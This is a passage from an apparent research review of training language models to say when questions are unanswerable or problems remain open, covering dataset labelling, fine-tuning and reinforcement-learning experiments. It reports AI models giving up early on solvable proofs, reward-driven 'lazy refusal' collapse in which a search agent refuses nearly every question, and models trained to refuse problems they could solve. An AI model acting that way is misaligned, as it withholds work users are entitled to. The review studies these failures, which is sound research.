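Teaching a model that open problems are hopeless could also make it try less. Barreto and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier. *OpenFrontiers* provides more systematic evidence that models give up too soon. Its developers gave seven models three hours to prove each of 40 recently solved results, without a search engine. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT models ended most attempts within minutes. When the researchers made the models resume until their time ran out, Sonnet went from 0 proofs to 4, and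 GPT-6.1-sol from 2 to 7. Sonnet often repeated that no progress was possible, even though all 40 problems have solutions. The researchers had removed the problems' status from the files, so Sonnet wasn't reacting to a label, but it may have recognised some of the problems.

### Updating labels by machine

A developer could have a language model read new papers and mark which open problems they solve. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this on their catalogues of 1,053 problems in database research and 1,000 in AI research. For each problem with relevant papers, a model read the titles and abstracts of up to eight and judged whether each paper advanced, restated, solved or refuted the problem, or was unrelated to it. Of about 3,400 verdicts, only seven were "solves" and 34 were "refutes". One of the researchers checked all 41 with a model's help and found nine correct, 30 partly correct and two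 wrong.

The result is worse than nine out of 41 for anyone who wants to update labels. Eight of the nine correct verdicts were "refutes" verdicts on papers that contradicted some claim in the problem's description. None of the 34 "refutes" verdicts showed that an open problem had a negative answer, and only one of the seven "solves" verdicts concerned a paper that closed the problem's central question. So just one verdict in 41 justified changing a label from "open". The researchers sorted the 32 verdicts that weren't fully correct by type of error:

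| What the model got wrong | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| It took the failure of current methods as proof that something can't be done | 9 |
| The paper settled only a special case | 6 |
| The evidence came from a related or more restricted setting | 6 |
| The paper answered or advanced a sub-question, but the model called this a refutation | 5 |
| The paper refuted a rival explanation or earlier result, not the problem itself | 4 |
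| Other | 2 |

For example, one problem is how to deal with test questions that leak into the training data of large models. The model marked it as solved because of a paper that demonstrated a fix on BERT, a much smaller model. Similar mistakes could happen in mathematics. In 2026 Bloom and three colleagues disproved a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers, but Quanta Magazine reported in August that the version for whole numbers was still open. A system given only the disproof might mark both versions as solved.

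The wording of the problems was partly to blame. Most entries in the AI catalogue are questions rather than claims, so a paper has nothing specific to refute. The model's confidence was somewhat informative, averaging 0.73 for correct verdicts on AI problems and 0.60 for partly correct ones, but the sample is too small to set a threshold. A system that read full papers might do better than one limited to abstracts.

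Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a machine should only propose a change of status and leave the decision to a person. Reviewing 41 proposals for some 2,000 problems is manageable. Solutions that the system misses are a greater danger for training data, because those problems keep their "open" label and no one has a reason to look at them. The researchers couldn't estimate how often the system missed a solution, since nobody has a reliable list of the problems solved in these fields.

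Expert review is also slow. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their work was checking whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. Their count of new solutions fell from nine to five during these checks.

### Dated labels and searches

A label that can't be kept current can at least be dated. "Listed as open on Erdős Problems on 10 October 2026" remains true after someone solves the problem, unlike "Nobody knows." A model trained on dated statements could learn to say how old its information is and that someone may have solved the problem since.

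*OpenFrontiers* stores a date with every status, but this is the date the source made the claim, and the source may not have searched for a solution in years. A more useful label would also give the date of the last search and who made it. Some problem pages on Bloom's site now contain this information. After the GPT-5 searches, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting reports of searches that found no solution. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate", which is apt because the first searches missed many solutions.

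A model with web access can check a problem's status when a user asks. The 40 solved problems in *OpenFrontiers* give an idea of how much this helps. With the full three hours, the seven models each proved between 0 and 7 of the results without search, and between 2 and 27 with the live web. Access to a snapshot of the literature from before the solutions appeared made little difference, so the gain came from finding the solutions themselves. Of the 181 successes with the live web across both versions of the test, 167 came after the model had opened a page containing a published solution. Problem 152, for example, had a public formal proof from April. All 28 attempts to prove it without the live web failed, while 11 of the 14 attempts with the live web succeeded.

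The task was to write a formal proof, so these scores don't measure how often a model would report a problem's status correctly. Reporting the status should be easier, because a model could find a solution without being able to turn it into a proof that passes the checker. But it could also misread a paper about a special case, as the model in the catalogue study did. Sawhney and Sellke told GPT-5 to search despite the label, whereas a model that has learned to answer "this is open" from memory may not search at all.

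For a model with tools, a good training response to an open problem would probably be to search and then give an answer that states the date it applies to. A model that can't search can only give the dated answer.

### Lists as tests

A developer who has trained a model on a list needs other problems to test the model's humility. The same problem often appears on several lists, so setting one list aside for testing isn't enough. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 formal statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that also supplied hundreds of records to *OpenFrontiers*. *OpenFrontiers* also includes Erdős Problems, and its developers didn't remove duplicates. A developer would have to match problems across lists and put every version of a problem in the same set, either training or testing.

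Published solutions also spoil the lists as tests of problem-solving, because the proofs can enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI suggests comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. *OpenFrontiers* also excludes problems that a model's own developer solved with AI, because the model may have learned from that work. For OpenAI models with a June cutoff, this leaves 15 of the 40 solved problems.

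Problems solved after a model's training cutoff are still useful for testing humility. If the model hasn't searched, it should say that the problem was open as of a given date.

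## Training experiments: supervised fine-tuning on questions without answers

Even a list with accurate, dated labels is useful for training only if it makes the model humbler about questions that aren't on the list. No published experiment appears to have tested this by fine-tuning a model on real open problems alone. The closest is the 2023 study by Amayuelas and colleagues, in which some of the unknown questions are unsolved problems. Other researchers have trained models on altered questions, invented terms and the models' own mistakes.

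### Fine-tuning on known unknowns

Amayuelas and colleagues called their dataset Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ). Each crowd worker received a category with examples, wrote a question of that kind, and explained why its answer is unknown. Three workers then voted on each question's category.

| Category | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 676 | 19.7% |
| Future | 659 | 19.2% |
| Ambiguous | 577 | 16.8% |
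| Counterfactual | 568 | 16.5% |
| False assumption | 520 | 15.1% |
| Unsolved problem | 437 | 12.7% |

The paper's examples of unsolved problems are popular mysteries, such as "Are there any aliens in the universe?", unlike the precise statements on mathematicians' lists. The researchers took the 3,447 matching known questions from three existing datasets. In the training data, the reply to each unknown question was "The question may be unknown because" followed by the worker's explanation.

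The KUQ study fine-tuned four versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. Two had 7 billion parameters and two had 13 billion, and one of each size had already been trained as a chatbot. The study then tested them on 1,377 KUQ questions and on SelfAware, a separate test by Yin and colleagues.

| Model | F1 on KUQ | F1 on SelfAware | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.561 → 0.685 | 0.454 → 0.595 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
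| 7B-Chat | 0.742 → 0.742 | 0.659 → 0.615 | 0.30 → 0.21 |
| 13B | 0.512 → 0.735 | 0.362 → 0.686 | 0.15 → 0.24 |
| 13B-Chat | 0.545 → 0.788 | 0.469 → 0.739 | 0.33 → 0.22 |

After training, 13B-Chat scored slightly higher on KUQ than GPT-4 did without such training (0.762). Much of its gain came from a low starting score, as the smaller 7B-Chat had started higher, at 0.742. The results for 7B-Chat are hard to interpret because its F1 stayed the same on KUQ and fell on SelfAware, while its equal error rate improved on both. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of unknown questions a model misses equals the share of known questions it wrongly flags. If both measures came from that threshold, as the paper describes, F1 should have improved too.

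The models needed only a few hundred examples. When the researchers varied the training set from 32 to 1,024 questions, the base models improved at about 256 and the chat models at about 512. Adding that many examples to a training set would take little work, but a model that changes after so few may have learned only a simple habit.

Accuracy on known questions fell in three of the four models, by a third in 13B-Chat. Amayuelas and colleagues call the drop slight and suggest that the models had begun to express too much uncertainty. Shorter replies may also explain some of the drop, because a reply counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, which favours long replies.

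In a separate test, the researchers told the models in the prompt that they could answer "It is unknown". Models without fine-tuning scored between 0.46 and 0.49, while models fine-tuned with this prompt scored between 0.49 and 0.69. For these older models, fine-tuning worked better than the instruction alone. All four models without fine-tuning scored lower with the instruction than without it, although the paper says it helped them.

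### What the KUQ models learned

A program scored each reply by its similarity to 16 stock phrases, such as "The answer is unknown". The training replies used nearly the same words, so fine-tuning taught the models the phrasing that scored well. Human raters agreed with the program on 98% of the fine-tuned 7B-Chat's replies to unknown questions, but on only 87% of the original model's. The original model may have expressed uncertainty in ways the program didn't detect, so part of the measured improvement could be a change of wording.

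The fine-tuned 13B-Chat had not learned to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. At its equal-error threshold, it hedged on about 25% of the known questions and answered 22% correctly, so it must have given a wrong answer without hedging to at least half of them. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the program could miss correct answers that were worded differently.

The training data probably encouraged this. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer only 15 to 33% of the known questions. Over half of these questions came from SQuAD, a reading test, and the models didn't see the passages the questions refer to. If the training questions were equally hard, most of the "known" examples taught the models to give definite answers to questions they couldn't answer. A developer who adds unsolved problems to a training set would have to check the ordinary questions in it just as carefully.

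Answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in style. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on only the word counts of each question. It separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.94 on both KUQ and SelfAware, and still reached 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. In both datasets, the answerable questions come from factual quizzes and reading tests, while the unanswerable ones come from elsewhere. The improvement on SelfAware after training on KUQ therefore isn't evidence of self-knowledge, since a classifier with no factual knowledge can also transfer between the two.

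Kamiński and colleagues also trained probes on the internal states of six recent open models to detect SelfAware's unanswerable questions. The probes did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on mathematics problems with missing information (AUC of 0.46 to 0.57). The researchers then removed the part of each model's internal state that word frequencies could predict. The probes improved on the mathematics problems in all six models, and in three of them the AUC reached 0.77 to 0.80. So the models may carry a more general signal that the difference in style obscures. The researchers regard the existence of a shared signal as unresolved, because the results also depended on which layer of the model they examined.

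The wording of a question about the future is good evidence that nobody has the answer yet, but the wording of a mathematical statement usually doesn't reveal whether someone has proved it. The study doesn't show whether training on KUQ helps with open problems. Amayuelas and colleagues trained 7B-Chat separately on each category, but they compared each model with the general one only on the category it had been trained on. They didn't test whether a model trained only on unsolved problems would hedge appropriately on anything else.

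Hedging by appearance fits the results best of the three things a model could learn. Memorised status can't explain improvement on new questions, unless many of them repeat the same few mysteries. Recognition of limits would have reduced the confident wrong answers to known questions. One of the paper's examples also looks like a habit of hedging. In an experiment where copies of a model debated their answers, the fine-tuned 7B-Chat was asked "What is the process of going somewhere?" and given five options. It first said the question might be unknown because it was vague, then chose the right option, "transporting". The fine-tuned model did better than the original in these debates, which the researchers attribute to its expressions of uncertainty, but in this case the uncertainty was misplaced.

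### Explaining why a question has no answer

An explanation of why a question has no answer gives readers more to check than a stock phrase does. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, to give such explanations. They wrote only 20 pairs of questions by hand, each made up of an answerable question and an unanswerable version of it. For example, "What fruit can be found at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy?" becomes unanswerable when "fruit" is changed to "animal".

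The models produced the rest of the training data themselves. Each model used the 20 pairs as a guide to rewrite 5,568 answerable questions as unanswerable ones and write explanations for them. It then scored how much each new question and reply differed in meaning from the original question and answer, and the researchers discarded pairs that were too similar. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining pairs and repeated the procedure for three rounds in total.

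The table gives average F1 for detecting unanswerable questions on two tests of 320 questions each. The comparison method is R-Tuning, which uses the model's own mistakes.

| Model and test | Untrained | R-Tuning | Self-generated explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, QnotA | 0.547 | 0.523 | 0.679 |
| Vicuna, KUQP | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.792 |
| LLaMA-2, QnotA | 0.430 | 0.554 | 0.626 |
| LLaMA-2, KUQP | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.736 |

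The models were less good at identifying why a question was unanswerable. Vicuna's F1 for sorting unanswerable questions by type rose from 0.076 to 0.436 on QnotA, a large improvement that still left many mistakes. Human raters gave Vicuna's replies higher marks for honesty (1.38) than for understanding the question (1.05). Deng and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes gave an honest reply without really understanding the question, a problem that graders would miss if they accepted any admission of ignorance.

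The questions in this study were incomplete, ambiguous, about the future, or based on a false premise. None were unsolved problems, and the method would be hard to extend to them. Changing "fruit" to "animal" reliably makes the Wimbledon question unanswerable, but changing a condition in a solved mathematical problem may produce another solved problem, an easy one, or an open one. The filter measures only the difference in meaning, so it couldn't distinguish these cases.

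### Invented terms

In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) avoided the problem of uncertain labels by asking about things that don't exist, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". They looked for each invented term in three search engines and in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text. These checks cut an earlier list of 909 terms to 676. Each test question combines an invented term with a real one, and a good reply explains the real term and says that the invented one doesn't exist. Larger models wrote the training replies.

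In a well-controlled experiment, the researchers replaced 8,961 of 68,856 ordinary training examples (about 13%) with questions from their dataset, HypoTermInstruct. They compared the original and modified data in 100 random training configurations for each of four models, making 800 runs. The test used new terms from two topics that the training data didn't cover.

| Median change, in percentage points | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | Gemma 3 4B, base | Gemma 3 4B, instruct |
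|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on invented terms | +0.19 | +1.15 | +24.95 | +25.91 |
| Factual accuracy of long answers (FactScore) | +0.39 | +0.86 | +0.69 | +0.61 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Safety score | −1.87 | −0.58 | −2.29 | −0.46 |
| "I don't know" replies about real terms | +0.10 | +0.19 | +1.84 | +1.41 |

The same data raised Gemma's score on invented terms by about 25 points and Llama's by about one point or less, so an experiment on a single model is not enough to generalise from. Over-refusal was small. Models said slightly more often that they didn't know a real term, but they ignored the term less often, so the share of substantive replies rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Safety scores fell significantly only in the base models. The researchers attribute this to the lack of examples of refusing harmful requests, and expect later safety training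 to correct it.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel argue that the models learned a general ability to recognise when they lack knowledge. The results rule out memorisation of the invented terms, and the questions about real terms show that the models weren't hedging on every question of that form. But many of the invented terms may sound invented, and a model could learn to distrust them without learning to doubt a wrong date or a false claim about a real person. FactScore is a better test of that, and every model gained less than one point on it. In one example from the paper, a trained model stopped writing a biography of the singer Liam Payne just as the comparison model began to invent an acting career for him. The researchers took their examples from the pairs of runs with the largest differences in score, so this one may not be typical.

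The target replies may also teach a model to say that an unfamiliar term doesn't exist, which will be wrong if the term names a product or theory that appeared after its training. "I don't recognise this term" would still be true, as would a statement that a problem was open on a given date.

### Labels based on the model's own knowledge

Like R-Tuning, most work on teaching models to abstain starts from the questions the models get wrong. For example, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as unknown if the initial model answers it incorrectly. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), a model trained this way may abstain too much or still hallucinate.

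A model can also learn to attach a level of confidence to each answer. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters answer about 20,000 questions, marked the answers right or wrong, and fine-tuned the models to predict the marks. About 1,000 marked answers were enough to beat methods that rely on prompting, and the benefit of adding more declined after about 5,000. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced the average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%.

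The trained models also gave lower confidence to the unanswerable questions in SelfAware than the prompting methods did. The training set contained only questions with known answers, so the models can't have learned this by imitating replies to unanswerable questions. This is some of the best evidence that different kinds of ignorance have something in common. But the transfer was from a model's own mistakes to questions without answers, and training on open problems requires transfer in the opposite direction.

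Kapoor and colleagues then tested whether the models were judging the answers or just recognising difficult subjects. They kept the marks but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the questions could help predict the marks. Training still worked surprisingly well, though significantly less well than with the original answers, so the models had apparently learned to do both. Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B did, which shows that the models weren't relying on special access to their own knowledge.

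More recent work uses finer labels than right and wrong. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) scores each training question by how well the model knows it. If the score is zero, the training reply gives an answer followed by a marker for "I don't know", which worked better than putting the marker first. In an experiment with Qwen 2.5-3B, the method made "I don't know" more precise than ordinary fine-tuning did, without a severe loss of accuracy. A similar reply to an open problem could give what is known and then state that the problem is unsolved.

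A model may answer a question wrongly even if it encountered the right answer in training. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, studied this with Pythia, a model whose pretraining text is public. They searched that text for a document containing the answer to each trivia question. If they found one, they labelled the question answerable, and otherwise the right reply was "I don't know". They used another language model to judge whether the documents were relevant, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 82.8% of the time.

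They report that 94.7% of the questions an earlier method would label unanswerable, because the model failed to answer them, were answerable by this standard. The same share of all questions in their test set (10,672 of 11,266) is answerable, so the figure mainly reflects how rarely the pretraining text lacked an answer to a trivia question, rather than a serious fault in the earlier method.

The two kinds of label also serve different purposes. The benchmark measures how well a model uses what it has seen, while over-refusal depends on what the model can answer. If Pythia saw a fact once and can't recall it, a user is better off with "I don't know" than with a guess, but the model loses credit on this benchmark for abstaining because the answer was in its training text.

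Fine-tuning helped only moderately in experiments by Kusuma and colleagues. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia scored 30.8 with a prompt that allowed "I don't know", 39.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 40.1 after R-Tuning. The score is a version of F1 that combines the share of attempted answers that were correct with the share of answerable questions answered correctly. Only about 5% of the training questions called for "I don't know", which may be one reason the models still rarely abstained.

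Letting the model search its own pretraining text worked much better. One fine-tuned copy judged whether the retrieved documents contained an answer and another wrote the reply, which raised the score to 58.6. Search without any fine-tuning scored 40.0, about the same as the best fine-tuned model without search. The full system also declined 87.6% of the questions in HoneSet, a set of 930 questions that people can't answer either. When a search finds no answer, the system can abstain on that basis, which a model without search can't do.

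### Newer models

The KUQ results are three years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the fine-tuning on current models. Researchers still use KUQ as a test, including as part of AbstentionBench. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on KUQ and two reading datasets. Before a model produced its first word, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an admission of ignorance. This comparison predicted what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

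Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether a model should answer or abstain, leaving the model itself unchanged. The classifier used the activity of the components that most affected whether the model answered, typically about 5% of the total. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It also worked on datasets it wasn't trained on. Extra examples of ignorance would therefore mainly need to teach newer models to use information they already have.

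Some of that improvement may not require unanswerable questions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models to compare two attempts at the same mathematics problem and decide which reasoning was more trustworthy. They argue that training a model to refuse can teach it to recognise only familiar cases. After further mathematics training, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an F1 of 66.4 on AbstentionBench, compared with 60.8 for standard training.

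Part of that gain seems to come from the amount of training. When Li and colleagues gave the standard method a similar number of examples, all answerable mathematics problems, the score rose to 64.4, leaving two points that the comparisons could explain. Before any of this training, the base model scored 54.2, and 70.2 when the prompt told it to abstain where appropriate.

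## Training experiments: reinforcement learning with unanswerable questions

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own replies instead of giving it replies to imitate. Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing over saying "I don't know".

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less than the original models, but they compared finished models and didn't control the training. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran the training themselves and tested whether unanswerable questions could counteract the drop in abstention.

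### The hallucination tax

"The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning" uses the term "hallucination tax" for a side effect of this training, in which the model becomes less willing to refuse and invents answers to unanswerable questions. The paper introduces a dataset for measuring and reducing this effect, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). OpenAI's o3-mini was asked to make 40,307 competition problems unanswerable by deleting a key fact, making a fact vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem doesn't mention, or removing the question itself. It could decline to alter a problem that wasn't suited to any of these changes.

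In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The numbers must be 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. The altered version omits "beginning with 1", so three other sets also fit, including 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with SUM replied "I don't know". It wrongly reasoned that infinitely many sets fit, rather than four, but the reward depended only on the final reply.

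Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 300 alterations and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's to be correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so even people with the relevant expertise found these judgments hard. If altered problems make up 10% of the training data and 13% of them are faulty, about 1.3% of all training questions have a bad label. Some of those labels reward the model for refusing a problem it could solve.

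Song and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with altered ones. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an ordinary problem or for "I don't know" on an altered one, and 0 for everything else.

Ordinary training, with no altered problems, lowered all four models' refusal rates, in some cases by more than 80%. On UMWP, a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. When SUM problems replaced 10% of the training data, the rate instead rose to 85%. The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture.

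| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, SUM test | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Refusal rate, UMWP | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Refusal rate, SelfAware | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.16 → 0.35 |
| Accuracy, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
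| Accuracy, AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

The loss of accuracy was usually small but fairly consistent. Across four models and five tests of solvable problems, accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons and rose in one. The largest drops were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so a drop of eight points is about three problems.

The right proportion of unanswerable problems depends on the model. Replacing 1% of the data with them had little effect. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed at 10% but refused about 90% of unanswerable problems at 30%. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of them, but its average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45.

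### Recognition of limits or a readier refusal?

Song and colleagues argue that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge rather than to react to superficial features. Their main evidence is that the models improved on SelfAware. The training problems in SUM were all mathematical, and most lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction. Many SelfAware questions, such as where all aliens are located, concern things that nobody knows, so the models can't have learned to refuse them by memorising similar questions in SUM.

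However, a model that had simply learned to say "I don't know" more often would get the same scores. The researchers used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 1.00. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.99. The tests with answerable questions were all in mathematics and physics, close to the problems on which training had rewarded answers. The paper reports accuracy on those tests but not refusals, so the lost points could be needless refusals or ordinary mistakes.

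Another possible explanation is the instruction in every training question, which invited the models to say "I don't know". During ordinary training, that answer never earned a reward, so the models could learn to ignore the instruction. With SUM in the mixture, the answer sometimes earned a reward of 1. The paper reports no test without the instruction, so the models may refuse less often when a user asks a question without it.

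In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) gave an untrained 3-billion-parameter model a prompt that allowed refusals. The model refused 82.3% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions but only 9.4% of those in their own, more varied test. A model may therefore need little more than such a prompt to score well on SelfAware. This fits the finding by Kamiński and colleagues that word counts alone largely separate SelfAware's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones.

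A fairer test of transfer needs answerable questions from a new subject. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On GSM8K math problems, the trained model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. They also used R-Tuning, the supervised method, to teach the same model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. That version refused 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and solved 2.4%. A model can therefore learn to refuse almost all questions, even in a new subject, and still score well on a test with only unanswerable ones.

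Models can also learn to always produce an answer and carry that habit over to other tasks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses a case in which training on GSM8K made a model hallucinate more about tools, and attributes the increase to this habit.

### Rewarding the explanation

The blackboard example shows that a model can earn the full reward for refusing even if its reason is wrong. Zhai and colleagues tried to prevent this in their model, Abstain-R1. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 for refusing and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. A separate 3-billion-parameter model compared each explanation with a reference. On an answerable question, Abstain-R1 earned 1 for the correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for refusing.

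They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% unanswerable problems. The table gives results on their own test, in percent.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
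| Untrained, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Trained with no penalty for needless refusals | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, because it answers more of them correctly than the untrained model. A better comparison is the version trained without unanswerable questions, which answered 67.5% correctly. By that comparison, training on unanswerable questions lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Abstain-R1 refused 20.4% of the answerable questions and, judging by the other version's score, could have answered perhaps half of those correctly.

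Putting five examples in the prompt produced most of the increase in refusals without any training. Removing the reward for explanations lowered the share of correct explanations only from 55.1% to 50.2%, but without the supervised stage the share was 8.5%. That stage was probably necessary because the automatic checker was strict. In a sample of 174 explanations, the checker accepted 61, while the stronger o4-mini accepted 153. A model that starts with poor explanations would therefore seldom earn the extra reward of 0.7.

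Abstain-R1 refused 91.4% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, nine percentage points more than the untrained model. The supervised examples included questions from KUQ, the dataset of known unknowns, so this gain doesn't establish transfer from mathematics either. PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, is more informative because it includes both questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer. Refusals rose from 35.8% to 60.6% on the first kind and only from 8.6% to 12.0% on the second. On a similar test of textbook knowledge, however, the refusal rate didn't improve.

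### Collapse into refusal

Abstain-R1's penalty for needless refusals mattered because refusing is much easier than solving a problem. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found an extreme example of this with search agents. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched Wikipedia over up to 20 turns to answer questions that require several facts. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for replying "not enough information". When the reward for refusing was 0, the trained agent refused 1.7% of questions and answered 49.3% correctly. When it was 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% and answered none correctly.

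In theory, a reward of 0.05 for refusing makes refusal worthwhile only when the chance of a correct answer is below 5%. But an untrained agent can refuse in one step, while answering correctly takes a series of successful searches. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tendency to refuse "lazy refusal".

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), probably makes the problem worse. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average, in proportion to

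advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 15 of 16 replies are wrong and earn 0, and the other is a refusal worth 0.05, the average is about 0.003 and the standard deviation about 0.012, so the refusal has an advantage of about 3.9. A correct answer worth 1 among 15 wrong ones would have the same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a tiny reward for refusing as much effect as the full reward for succeeding on questions the agent can't yet solve. As the agent refuses more, it makes fewer attempts and has less chance to improve. Once all 16 replies are refusals, every advantage is zero and the reward can't reverse the change. Zhang and colleagues had also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

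Penalties for wrong answers can cause a similar collapse. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. The model was initially correct on 70.1% of the questions it answered, so answering and abstaining had equal expected rewards at a penalty of 2.34 (0.701 ÷ 0.299).

At four times this penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had always solved, although it should still have answered any problem it had more than about a 90% chance of solving. At penalties below 2.34, it still answered most of the problems on which it should have abstained. The training mainly changed the model's general tendency to answer, whereas threshold scoring requires a separate decision on each question.

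Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, so it cannot teach a model to refuse if the model never does. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0% in its baseline models. Its method copies each failed attempt, replaces the wrong answer in the copy with a refusal, and gives the copy a reward of 0 and the original a reward of −1.

Zhang and colleagues compared several remedies for their search agent. One was a "cold start", in which they first fine-tuned the agent on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. With the cold start, a refusal reward of 0.2 produced a refusal rate of 24% instead of 92%. The fixed reward still reduced correct answers from 55.2% of all questions to 48.8%.

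They also tried mixing unanswerable questions into the training data, as Song and colleagues had done, and the effect depended on whether the agent had been given a cold start. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, an agent without the cold start refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. With the cold start and the same proportion, the agent refused only 1.8%. A mixture that works for one model may therefore make another much less accurate or have almost no effect on it.

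Their preferred remedy sets the refusal reward separately for each question. They estimate the agent's chance of success, p, from an earlier version that never abstains, and set the base reward at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor. At γ = 0.2, refusing a question that the agent solves half the time earns about 0.13, while refusing one it solves 5% of the time earns about 0.45. They reduce these rewards when the agent refuses more often than the estimates justify. With the cold start, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

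*TIAR* uses the success rate within the current group of replies instead of an earlier estimate. It strengthens abstentions when most attempts fail and weakens them when most succeed. In a single training run, it beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test datasets. Both methods need a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, which is easy when the question has a known answer.

### Rewards for real open problems

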